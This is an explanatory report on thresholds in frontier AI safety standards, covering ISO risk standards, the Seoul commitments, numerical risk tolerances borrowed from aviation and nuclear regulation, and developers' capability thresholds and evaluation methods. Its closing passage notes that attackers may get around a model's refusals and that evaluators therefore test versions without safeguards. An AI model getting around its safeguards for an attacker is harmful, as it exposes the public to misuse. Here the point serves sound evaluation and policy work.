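# Capability and risk thresholds in frontier AI standards

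## What a threshold in a safety standard is

A threshold in an AI safety standard is a limit, set in advance, that changes what a developer may do once a model reaches it. The developer may then have to add protections or keep the model off the market. Thresholds matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because banks, novelists and people planning cyberattacks can all use the same model. Most existing AI standards contain no such thresholds.

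BSI, the British standards body, describes a standard in *What is a standard* as "an agreed way of doing something". In a consensus standard, the interested parties agree on the text under the standards body's rules, after considering substantial objections. Standards are usually voluntary, but the law sometimes gives firms a reason to follow them. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a provider that follows the officially adopted European standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume that its product meets the Act's corresponding requirements. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) points out that the Act states its safety requirements only in outline, so much of what the law means in practice depends on the standards.

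### Following a process and meeting a limit

A restaurant kitchen can be subject to two different kinds of rule. One requires the owner to work out where food could go bad, write a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan, which an inspector checks by reading it. The other requires the fridge to stay at 5 degrees Celsius or colder, which an inspector checks with a thermometer.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave the planning rule its academic name. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan for a public goal but lets them choose how to reach it; food safety is one of the article's case studies. The fridge rule is performance-based, since it fixes a result. A prescriptive rule fixes the means, and Coglianese gives the example of an order to install a warning sign in a certain colour scheme. In AI, "assess the risk from your model and treat it" is a process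 requirement, and "keep the risk below X" is a performance requirement.

In practice, the two rules differ in who decides how safe is safe enough. Under the planning rule, a cook can write a conscientious plan, follow it exactly and conclude that 9 degrees is fine. But a planning rule works even where nobody knows the right temperature or has a thermometer, and that has been roughly the situation for AI. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece against a specification, but they can judge most machine-learning systems only by testing them, and good test results are a weak guide to how a system will behave in a new setting. Pouget and Zuhdi say this is why so many AI standards concentrate on governance and human control and stay vague on technical specifics.

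They also give an example of the alternative from a mature field. The European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose HIV or SARS-CoV-2 sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should carry out the test, which figures to record, and the score a test must exceed to be accepted. Only the score is a threshold in the strict sense, but it would mean little without the other requirements, because a manufacturer could choose experiments that its test was likely to pass. A threshold in a standard therefore needs a measuring procedure, and much of the difficulty with AI thresholds is in defining that procedure.

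### Risk, residual risk and marginal risk

The word "risk" has two official meanings. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation using the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. This definition suits a company deciding whether to enter a new market better than it suits people living next to a chemical plant. Safety engineers use a narrower meaning from ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability of harm to people with the severity of that harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the narrower meaning for frontier AI, and this report uses it from here on.

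Manufacturers commonly combine severity and likelihood in a grid. Severity ranges from temporary discomfort to permanent injury or death, and likelihood ranges from rare to frequent. Manufacturers place each hazard in a square, and each square has a risk level. To decide whether to sell the product, a manufacturer also needs a separate policy stating which squares are acceptable. The threshold is the boundary between the acceptable and unacceptable squares.

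Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer applies safeguards, which are measures to lower the risk from a model, such as restricting who may use it or monitoring what they do with it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safeguards would contribute to ten serious cyberattacks a year, and that monitoring and refusals cut this to four, which is the residual risk. If the attackers behind three of those four could have done as well with a rival's model, the marginal risk measured against that model is one attack a year. A standard that allows two attacks a year would therefore rule the model out if the limit applies to residual risk, but not if it applies to marginal risk.

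Developers of frontier models increasingly rely on marginal risk, and Ziosi and colleagues find that they measure it against various baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. It is also reasonable to ask whether holding back one model does any good when an equivalent is easily available.

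A limit on marginal risk can let total risk grow because the baseline moves with each release. If ten releases each increase risk by 10 per cent over the one before, they all pass a test that allows a 10 per cent increase, but the last carries about 2.6 times the risk at the start. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. The limit can hold total risk down only if somebody sets the baseline at a fixed date or level.

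### What the ISO standards leave open

Three international documents dominate this field. ISO 31000 covers managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission, adapts that guidance to AI. CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is the European edition. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Organisations can seek certification against these requirements.

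All three leave the acceptable level of risk to the organisation. Under the ISO 31000 clause "Defining risk criteria", the organisation sets the criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains that an organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification must assess the likelihood and impact of AI risks, both to itself and to society, and compare the results with risk criteria. Organisations that discussed the standard with the AI Standards Hub, a British programme, said that controls need to reflect an organisation's own appetite for risk and that some AI systems need no controls. Pouget and Zuhdi looked at ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the comparable American framework, and found that each requires criteria for acceptable risk but none gives meaningful guidance on how to set them. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard, reach the same estimate from the same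 assessment of the same model, and make opposite decisions about releasing it.

Galisai (2026), writing about European AI standards, argues that general standards should set process obligations and leave thresholds and acceptance criteria to sector-specific profiles. A medical profile could state an error rate for software that reads X-rays, because doctors know how much harm a missed tumour does. The scheme leaves a gap for frontier models because they are general-purpose and don't belong to any one sector. No medical or automotive committee will write the limit for a model that can also help design a pathogen.

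Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to individuals. It added that this work does not address many systems based on generative AI. ISO is revising ISO 31000. By June 2026 the third edition was at the committee-draft stage, with the comment period closed, and the 2018 text stays in place until that edition replaces it.

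### Three things a threshold can measure

Proposals to fill the gap differ in what they would limit. A *risk tolerance*, which some writers call a risk threshold, is a level of risk that a developer must not exceed, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. A *threshold on dangerous capabilities* is a level of a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the risk counts as unacceptable unless specified safeguards are in place. A *threshold on general capability* is a level of overall ability, regardless of particular dangers, and is usually set using a stand-in such as the amount of computation used to train the model.

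The three thresholds can give different results for the same model. In an invented example, a small firm has trained a model called Heron, mainly on biology papers. The firm plans to sell access to forty hospital laboratories whose staff it has vetted. It then considers letting anyone download the model instead. The limits and figures below are also invented.

| Threshold | Heron sold to forty vetted laboratories | Heron free to download |
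|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance: at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people | 1 in 100,000: within the limit | 1 in 1,000: over the limit |
| Dangerous capability: 60% on a test of hazardous laboratory skills | 75%: over, so safeguards are required | 75%: over, so safeguards are required |
| General capability: 10²⁶ operations of training computation | 2 × 10²⁵: under, so no duties apply | 2 × 10²⁵: under, so no duties apply |

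Heron falls below the computation limit because it is small and specialised, yet an enormous model would exceed the limit even if its developer had removed all its knowledge of biology. The laboratory test flags Heron, but gives the same result for two plans whose risks differ a hundredfold. The risk tolerance distinguishes the plans because it is the only one of the three that takes account of who will have access to the model and what they are likely to do with it.

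The closer a threshold is to the harm people care about, the harder it is to tell whether a model has crossed it, which is a reason for standards not to use risk tolerances alone. To arrive at the 1 in 100,000, the firm had to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed with Heron's help and how many people would die. No outsider can check that figure by running an experiment, but an outsider can rerun the laboratory test in an afternoon and read the amount of computation off the firm's records.

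In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some participants valued limits on training computation because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others thought that developers could game the limits or that the limits would soon stop working. Participants widely agreed that training computation is too imperfect a proxy to determine, on its own, whether a system poses unacceptable risks. Companies have mostly based their thresholds on dangerous capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances, such as who the likely attackers are, which is the weakness the two plans for Heron illustrate.

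### From company policies to shared commitments

Thresholds for frontier AI began as company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Such published policies on how a developer will assess and manage severe risks from its models are now called frontier safety frameworks. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes their shared logic. The company specifies in advance which capabilities would make it too dangerous to continue without further protection. If tests show that a model has reached one of them, the company applies the matching safeguards, and if those look insufficient, it stops scaling up or deploying the model.

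Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued a guide to what those policies might contain, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). The guide recommended thresholds tied to "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also recommended reassessing residual risk once safeguards were in place, and setting deliberately cautious limits so that a developer would not pass the dangerous level before noticing. The guide acknowledged that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably.

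The early frameworks fell well short of that criterion. One criticism Pistillo collects is that reasonable observers could disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic still had not defined its highest capability thresholds.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government reported that sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies may continue developing and deploying a model that reaches a threshold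 only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies decide which risks are intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" that may include their home governments. They must explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But they may base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors, and the text gives no figures and names no capabilities. The Seoul commitments require each company to set and publish its own limit. This goes further than the ISO standards, because a company that publishes a limit can be caught breaking it, but it does not make one company's limit comparable with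 another's.

At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, and by 7 February the UK government had added more names to the list. Seventeen Chinese developers had meanwhile made similar voluntary commitments, including a promise, quoted by Pistillo, to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

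From 2025 on, thresholds began to move from voluntary policies into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, US laws and new standards projects. The drafters of those texts faced the question of how to define acceptance criteria for frontier AI that have a meaningful connection to actual harms. ISO had left that question to each organisation, and Seoul had left it to each company. Ziosi and colleagues still listed it as open in 2026.

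## Risk tolerance stated as a number

A quantitative risk tolerance sets a maximum probability for a harm and usually puts a number on its severity too. An example is "at most 1 chance in 10,000 a year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people." "Catastrophic risk must be very low" is not quantitative, and a developer and its critics could both accept it yet disagree about whether each model meets it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical tolerances for decades. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, published alongside its ratings of AI companies' risk management, the non-profit SaferAI wrote that no AI company was doing so.

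### Three ways to write the limit

A probability cap limits the chance of a named event. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Such a cap is easy to understand and needs only one probability, but it covers only the event it names. A cap on the chance of an attack that kills at least a thousand people treats a thousand deaths the same as ten million, and it would allow a hundred attacks that killed nine hundred people each.

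An expected-harm cap limits the average harm. A developer calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm per success. In an invented example, 200 attempts a year, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 50 deaths per success give 10 expected deaths a year. This form of cap counts harms of every size, but it does not distinguish a steady toll from a rare disaster. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the same as a product that kills exactly 100 people every year.

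Few people would think these two equally acceptable. Society can count the 100 deaths, compensate the families and withdraw the product after the first year. The other product would probably kill nobody for centuries, so people could not learn from experience whether the true chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A million deaths at once could also overwhelm the institutions that would have to respond.

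A third form handles this with a curve that lowers the allowed probability as severity rises. The highest allowed yearly frequency of an event that kills N or more people is usually C divided by N to the power a. The constant C sets how strict the curve is, and the exponent a sets how steeply it falls. If a is 1, ten times the deaths means a tenth of the allowed frequency, which roughly matches an expected-harm cap. Dutch nuclear rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, set a to 2, so an accident with ten deaths may have a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000, and one with a hundred deaths at most 1 in 10 million.

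The table below applies each form to the same two products. The limits are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are far too lax for real use. Both curves allow at most one event with 100 deaths per year.

| Limit | 1 in 10,000 a year of a million deaths | One event with 100 deaths every year |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100,000 a year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths | Ten times over | Within the limit |
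| At most 100 expected deaths a year | At the limit | At the limit |
| Curve with a = 1 | At the limit | At the limit |
| Curve with a = 2 | 10,000 times over | At the limit |

The steep curve implies that a death in a disaster counts for more than a death in a small accident, so a regulator who followed it would spend more to prevent the first than the second. That is hard to defend to the family of someone who died in a small accident. There is still good reason for some steepness in frontier AI, because the outcomes that worry people most include ones from which a society might not recover. But the curve is hard to apply in practice because it is strictest where there is the least evidence.

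### The figures for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a stepped version of such a curve. Its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for a manufacturer to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. It sorts failures by severity and gives an allowed average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class of failure | Effect on the aircraft and passengers | Allowed probability per flight hour |
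|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure has a rough origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of these, so they set a limit of 1 in 10 million for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the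 limit, or 1 in a billion.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of components. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about 1 in 10 billion. The component rates come from testing and service. The FAA explained in an earlier version of the guidance, from 1988, that the numerical criteria themselves drew on historical data about accidents and hazardous incidents. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so manufacturers must also check whether a fire, a design mistake or a maintenance error could disable both channels at once.

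Even with all this data, the FAA does not rely on the number alone. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and a design that meets the billion-hour figure can still fail to comply if experience shows that the failure happens. The agency reserves the figures for "statistically controllable" hazards and considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. It also exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirements, because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate the probabilities. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

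These exemptions matter more for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure does. Estimating misuse risk mostly means estimating human behaviour, such as how many people will try, how skilled they are, and whether they give up. Failures are also less likely to be independent, since a trick that gets past the safeguards on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them. Much of what a frontier developer would have to estimate is therefore the kind of hazard that aviation regulators handle without a probability.

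### The figures for nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its limits relative to the dangers people already face. According to a staff paper from 2000, the NRC wants an average person living near a plant to have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from all other accidents. A second goal limits the risk of fatal cancer in the area to 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from other causes. If 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first goal limits the risk to 1 in 2 million a year.

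A limit on the risk to each person does not limit the size of a disaster. A plant beside a village of a thousand people and a plant beside a city of a million can both meet the American goals, although the same accident might kill a thousand times as many people near the city. The Dutch curve accounts for the size of a disaster because it is based on deaths per accident. A standard for frontier AI would need something similar, since an annual risk of 1 in 2 million per person comes to about 4,000 expected deaths a year across the world's population.

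Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two figures. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as too high to impose on a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This avoids a weakness of schemes with a single limit, under which a company can stop improving safety once it meets the limit.

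The American goals influenced decisions chiefly through the guidelines the NRC uses when it considers requiring upgrades to existing plants. The goals were not themselves a regulation. So nuclear power, which people often cite as the model of regulation by numbers, is a precedent for using a risk tolerance to guide other rules rather than as a test that each plant must pass.

Early nuclear risk estimates were also poor. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that producing them was still worthwhile because it made experts publish their methods and invited outside criticism, which led to better estimates and safer reactors. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a similar debate at a session it held with the UK AI Security Institute at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Some participants warned against the analogy with nuclear power and aviation because frontier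 models are new, constantly changing and general-purpose, with little data on past incidents. Others answered that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

That answer is a good reason to start making estimates, but a weaker reason to expect them to improve at the same pace. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, so engineers can collect failure data and correct their models. Developers replace a frontier model within months, so by the time anyone learns how criminals used it, those criminals may be using a more capable successor.

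### Why Koessler and colleagues would not let the number decide

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more "principled" than capability thresholds. The purpose of a limit is to prevent harm, and risk measures harm directly, by its likelihood and severity. A capability matters only because it changes how likely or severe the harm is. A limit on risk can also take account of who has access to the model, as the two plans for Heron showed, and it can hold biological and cyber dangers to the same standard. Capability thresholds written by different teams may allow very different amounts of harm.

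Their next premise is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Suppose a developer must keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 a year and estimates it at 1 in 50,000, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5 million, so an estimate below the limit is weak evidence that the risk is below it. The developer also makes the estimate itself, usually with a release date approaching, and with this much uncertainty it can find defensible assumptions that produce the answer it wants.

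Because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk tolerances, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to develop and release. In the earlier invented example, a company that tolerates 10 expected deaths a year, and expects 200 attempts with 50 deaths per success, can accept a success rate of at most 1 in 1,000. It then asks its biologists which laboratory skills would push the rate above that if a novice could perform them with the model's help, and it builds a test for those skills, the result of which determines what the company must do.

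This procedure still depends on an unreliable estimate. If the company should have expected 2,000 attempts instead of 200, its capability threshold is ten times too lax, and careful testing will not reveal the mistake. But the procedure has two advantages. First, the company makes the estimate before a particular product depends on it, when there is less temptation to bias the answer and more time for outsiders to criticise it. Second, once the threshold exists, others can rerun the test if they dispute whether a model has crossed it. The company has to revisit its assumptions regularly, because the number of attackers can change while the test stays the same.

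SaferAI goes further, claiming that companies cannot avoid choosing a number. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* illustrates this with a conversation its authors say they often had. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because a scenario with more than a million deaths remains quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5 per cent and, when asked, calls that acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and the risk of inaction is at least as high. Their remaining disagreement is about how much risk is worth taking, which no test of the model could settle. A company that publishes only a capability threshold has already decided how much risk to accept, but has not disclosed its decision.

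In practice, SaferAI's proposal is close to the one from Koessler and colleagues, since it also starts with a risk tolerance and derives pairs of capability thresholds and safeguard objectives from it. SaferAI is more optimistic about regulation, however, and suggests that a regulator could impose a risk tolerance more easily than capability thresholds, which would soon become outdated as the technology changes. A tolerance seems easier to write into law, since a figure such as "1 in 10,000" can stand for twenty years. But it seems doubtful that it would be easier to enforce, because the regulator would have to dispute each developer's risk estimate with little evidence of its own.

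The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, similarly describes risk thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as the most directly linked to harm but currently hard to implement. The 166 experts surveyed for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* also generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks were lacking. Koessler and colleagues would give risk tolerances a more direct role in decisions if estimates became more reliable. It is too early to say that this has happened, since Ziosi and colleagues still found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI in April 2026.

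### Five developers and one tolerance

Suppose a government decides society can tolerate 1 chance in 10,000 a year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people, and writes this figure into a standard as the limit for each developer. Five developers each build a model whose risk is right at the limit. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, five times what the government meant to allow, although every developer has complied.

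Koessler and colleagues point out that thresholds with a narrower scope have to be stricter. The limit for one company should be lower than the limit for the industry, and the limit for one model or one kind of attack should be lower still. If an industry limit of 1 in 10,000 is divided equally among five developers, with four models each and three kinds of attack, each combination gets a limit of 1 in 600,000. British officials used the same method to divide Concorde's risk limit among a hundred possible failures.

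The division worked for Concorde because the British and French manufacturers were designing a single aircraft and could list its systems. In AI, a sixth developer may enter the market next year, and the other five would have to tighten their limits to keep the total the same. Equal shares would also give a firm with ten thousand users the same allowance as one with a billion. Someone has to track the total and assign the shares, and a company setting its own tolerance cannot do that because it does not know its rivals' estimates.

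Adding the risks together can also overstate the total. If the same few criminals would use whichever of the five models was most convenient, four of the models may add almost nothing. But this overlap creates a problem for any limit on added risk. Suppose that having at least one such model available creates a risk of 5 in 10,000. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, given the other four, so all five pass. Koessler and colleagues raise this problem of counting rivals' models in the baseline. The way to avoid it is to measure all five models together against a world that contains none of them, then divide the total risk among the developers.

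### A model that raises one risk and lowers another

Suppose a model helps criminals attack hospitals' computers, causing 40 expected deaths a year, but also helps hospitals find and repair the same weaknesses, preventing 60. The model exceeds a tolerance of 10 expected deaths a year if only the harm counts. If the developer can subtract the benefit, the model prevents a net 20 deaths a year, and a rule that keeps it off the market would increase deaths.

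Subtraction is easiest to defend here because the harm and the benefit are of the same kind and fall on the same patients. It is harder to defend when a model both makes an engineered pandemic more likely and speeds up cancer research. The developer would have to weigh a small chance of a huge loss against a probable gain, and each of the three forms of tolerance can lead to a different answer. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, makes this point about industrial plants and concludes that society cannot rely on individuals to weigh risk against benefit for themselves.

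Aviation standards do not allow this kind of trade. Each catastrophic failure has to meet its own limit, so a manufacturer cannot offset a dangerous fuel system with excellent brakes. The same rule for AI would prevent a developer from using optimistic forecasts about medicine to justify almost any danger, which is a worry when the person who says inaction is just as risky works for the company that wants to act. But the rule would also sometimes block a model that would have saved more people than it harmed.

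It is better to account for the benefits when choosing the limit. A legislature can decide that AI is valuable enough to justify a looser tolerance than it would accept from a fireworks factory. In its 1992 document on nuclear power stations, the HSE accepted that the same limits need not apply to every industry. Once the limit is set, each developer has to meet it without claiming further credit for the benefits of its own product. Where a product both causes and prevents the same kind of harm, as with the hospitals, a standard could let the developer subtract the harm prevented if it has measured that effect and not just predicted it.

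### Who may decide what risk others bear

The tolerance itself cannot be calculated. Whoever chooses 1 in 10,000 over 1 in a million is deciding how much danger other people will live with, usually without asking them. Participants at the summit session recognised that thresholds involve many value judgements, and the OECD adds that a precise-looking probability can hide them.

Developers have a practical claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they know their models best, can act immediately, and already have that choice under the Seoul commitments. But a developer collects the revenue from a release and bears only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that conflicts of interest could influence the process, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below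 a threshold. Expertise gives a company a good claim to estimate the risk, but no particular claim to decide how much of it other people should accept.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, a view with a long tradition behind it. According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, Parliament's elected representatives define the British public's attitude to major industrial hazards, with support from experts and in consultation with those who may benefit or be harmed. Parliament then empowers the HSE to enforce the result, and voters can remove a government that gets it wrong. This argument is weaker when harm crosses borders. A pandemic that began with the help of an American model would kill people in Kenya and Peru, who have no vote in American elections. A government that hosts a profitable AI industry also has a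 conflict of interest. The survey's participants generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

Experts have often doubted the public's ability to take part. The HSE recalled in 1992 that many experts thought quantified risk was too difficult for most people to grasp, and that others believed most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. The HSE disagreed, and said the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how they are controlled. It later consulted on its general criteria for tolerable risk and received over 150 responses. Most were favourable, and the HSE reported finding no area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties. This is encouraging, but 150 responses are a small sample of a country, and people who respond to a government consultation are not typical of those who bear the risk.

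A panel of ordinary citizens can decide whether a million deaths at once is worse than the same number spread over a century, and whether it would accept a slightly higher risk of attack in exchange for better medicine, but it cannot check a developer's claim that 200 people a year will attempt to make a pathogen. It therefore makes sense for the public and its representatives to choose the level and shape of the curve, and for technical experts independent of the developer to examine the estimates. The experts in the survey were less sure how to justify any particular figure. They reached no consensus on the options they were given, which included people's preferences, expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis.

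Until a legislature sets a numerical risk tolerance, developers will keep setting it through their choice of capability thresholds and safeguards. They could at least publish the number they have in mind. SaferAI complains that unexplained capability thresholds leave critics nothing to argue against. Critics could challenge a stated figure, such as "we accept a 1 in 1,000 chance a year."

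## Thresholds on dangerous capabilities

Most developers set their limits with capability thresholds, and crossing one does not by itself prevent a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two decisions. Developers first use the capability threshold to decide whether the model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it could, they add safeguards and then decide whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further.

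### The parts of a threshold

By May 2025, six large developers had published thresholds for biological misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that these were slight variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This definition specifies an actor, a task, an amount of help and a baseline, but not the evidence that would show a model had crossed the threshold.

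The choice of actor matters because a model can greatly help a novice by explaining steps that a trained biologist already knows. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors, although several companies also had thresholds for helping experts create something new. For cyber risks, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that company frameworks generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most damage. These attackers may gain less from a model, but a small gain for them could matter more than a large gain for an amateur.

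The task can be a single step in an attack or the whole attack. A single step is easier to test, but a person who gets help with it may fail at the next one. The Forum warns that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory. Amazon and Meta partly addressed this by asking whether people could carry out the work "reliably" or "consistently" with the model's help. The task also needs a level of severity, which companies usually describe with words such as "catastrophic" or "mass casualty". Britain's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a comparison, uses figures of more than 1,000 deaths or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds.

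Every biological threshold in the Forum's comparison described the amount of help, or uplift, with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". These words leave room for interpretation. Suppose 2 in 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work using a search engine, and 6 in 100 complete it with the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but raised it by only four percentage points. One company could call this significant and another could disagree without either misreading its own policy.

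Whether four points matter depends on how many people will try. They mean eight more successes a year if there are 200 real attempts a year, but only one more every five years if there are five. A developer that has stated a risk tolerance can use it to calculate how much uplift it can accept, while a developer without one has to judge for itself what counts as "significant". The Forum suggested in May 2025 that the industry agree on what the word means, and made the same suggestion for cyber in February 2026.

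The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift just as much. If 5 in 100 novices could already succeed with last year's models, the new model's uplift falls from four points to one. OpenAI's biological threshold compared the model with tools available in 2021, Anthropic's used a 2023 baseline, and Amazon's used other publicly available research and tools. A fixed year prevents the slow rise in total risk that a moving baseline permits, but the Forum worries that it may become too inflexible as the world changes. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against over time, because researchers in 2026 can keep newer models away from a control group but can't make the participants forget what they have already learned from them.

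### Why the industry prefers capability thresholds

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum presented capability thresholds as a compromise because they are more closely tied to harm than limits on training computation and easier to measure than risk. The Forum prefers them only for now, and expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust ways of estimating risk become available.

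Koessler and colleagues take a similar view, but they want companies to start from a stated risk tolerance. The Forum's guidance starts from threat models, or accounts of how an attacker might use a model to cause harm, and does not require a number. That suits its members, because a company that decides what "significant" means also decides whether its own product has crossed the threshold. The argument about measurement is still good, but it supports numerical capability thresholds better than the ones companies have written.

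The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from a harm that must not happen. The developer writes scenarios that lead to the harm and tests whether its model would enable any of them. A scenario can stay the same even when the relevant skills change, but it is hard to write scenarios that cover everything an attacker might think of.

For cyber capabilities, the Forum suggests that a mixed approach may work better. A developer would use training compute to decide which models to examine, then compare each of those with a reference model to see whether its abilities differ materially. This saves effort on models plainly behind the frontier, but it would still miss a small specialist model with a dangerous skill.

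### What counts as evidence of crossing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sets out three common kinds of assessment. The one that needs the fewest resources compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant tests, the developer can infer that it has not crossed the threshold. This works for models behind the frontier, but it cannot show that a model is below the threshold if that model outperforms all its predecessors.

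In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify the obstacles that stop people from causing the harm, and evaluators then test whether the model removes them. If novices mostly fail because they lack laboratory skills, and the model can't supply those skills, the developer has some reason to think the model is below the threshold. This inference depends on the experts listing the right obstacles, and one that stops a careful academic may not stop someone willing to improvise.

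In a threat simulation, which does not rely on that list, novices work through a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. This provides the most direct evidence of uplift available, but it is slow and needs many people. In the invented trial above, two groups of 20 would average 0.4 successes without the model and 1.2 with it. The chance that nobody in the group with the model would succeed is almost three in ten, and a developer could mistake that result for evidence of safety.

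Evaluators can also underestimate a model's capabilities if it refuses to help. An attacker may get around this safeguard, so the capability threshold concerns what the model could do if it cooperated. Anthropic therefore included a version without the usual safeguards in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the models search and research tools, and for each automated test it reported the highest score from any version.

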